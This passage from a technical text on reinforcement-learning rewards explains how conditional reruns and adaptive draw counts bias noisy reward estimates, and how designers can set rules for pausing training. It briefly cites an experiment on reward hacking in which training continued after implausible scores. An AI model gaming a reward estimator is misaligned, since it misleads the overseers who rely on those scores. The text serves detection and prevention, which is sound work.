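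The same idea adds bias when it is used to compute a training reward. Suppose the code runs the estimator a second time only if the first score exceeds a threshold, and then averages the two. This corrects lucky first scores but not unlucky ones. With normal errors of standard deviation σ, it lowers the average reward by up to 0.2σ, most for outputs whose true reward is at the threshold. The bias penalises outputs with noisy scores. Code that reruns *low* scores, perhaps because they look like failures, has the opposite bias and rewards noise.

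These rules break the zero-mean condition that Timor and colleagues need for an unbiased gradient. The code can restore it by using the first score only to decide how many fresh runs to make, with at least one for every output, and computing the reward from the fresh runs alone. For log evidence, each run should also use the same number of draws inside the logarithm, or high-scoring outputs will have a smaller downward bias than the rest.

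Adding draws until k̂ drops below 0.7 causes a similar problem. The code tends to stop when the sample happens to lack large weights, which makes the estimate too low. A separate pilot run can set the number of draws instead. If the pilot gives a k̂ of 0.6, the minimum under the rule of thumb is 316 draws, and the code then estimates the evidence from new draws.

### When to stop training

Some scores justify stopping training immediately, such as a positive log evidence for coin tosses. Karwowski and colleagues continued training after such scores. That suited an experiment on hacking, but it would be a bad rule for a system that someone intends to use.

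Most signs are gradual, so before training, designers need to write down a rule for acting on them. A reasonable rule is to pause training when the training estimate has risen over several checks but the more resource-intensive estimate, averaged over random outputs, has not. If most of the overshoot is luck, designers can use more draws or select less strongly. If most is bias, they need to repair or replace the estimator before continuing.

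Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. Lowering the chance for each check to 0.25 per cent reduces the total to about 5 per cent, but real problems then take longer to detect. A looser limit is usually acceptable if the first response to an alarm is to repeat the check with fresh runs, because a false alarm then leads only to a pause and some rescoring.
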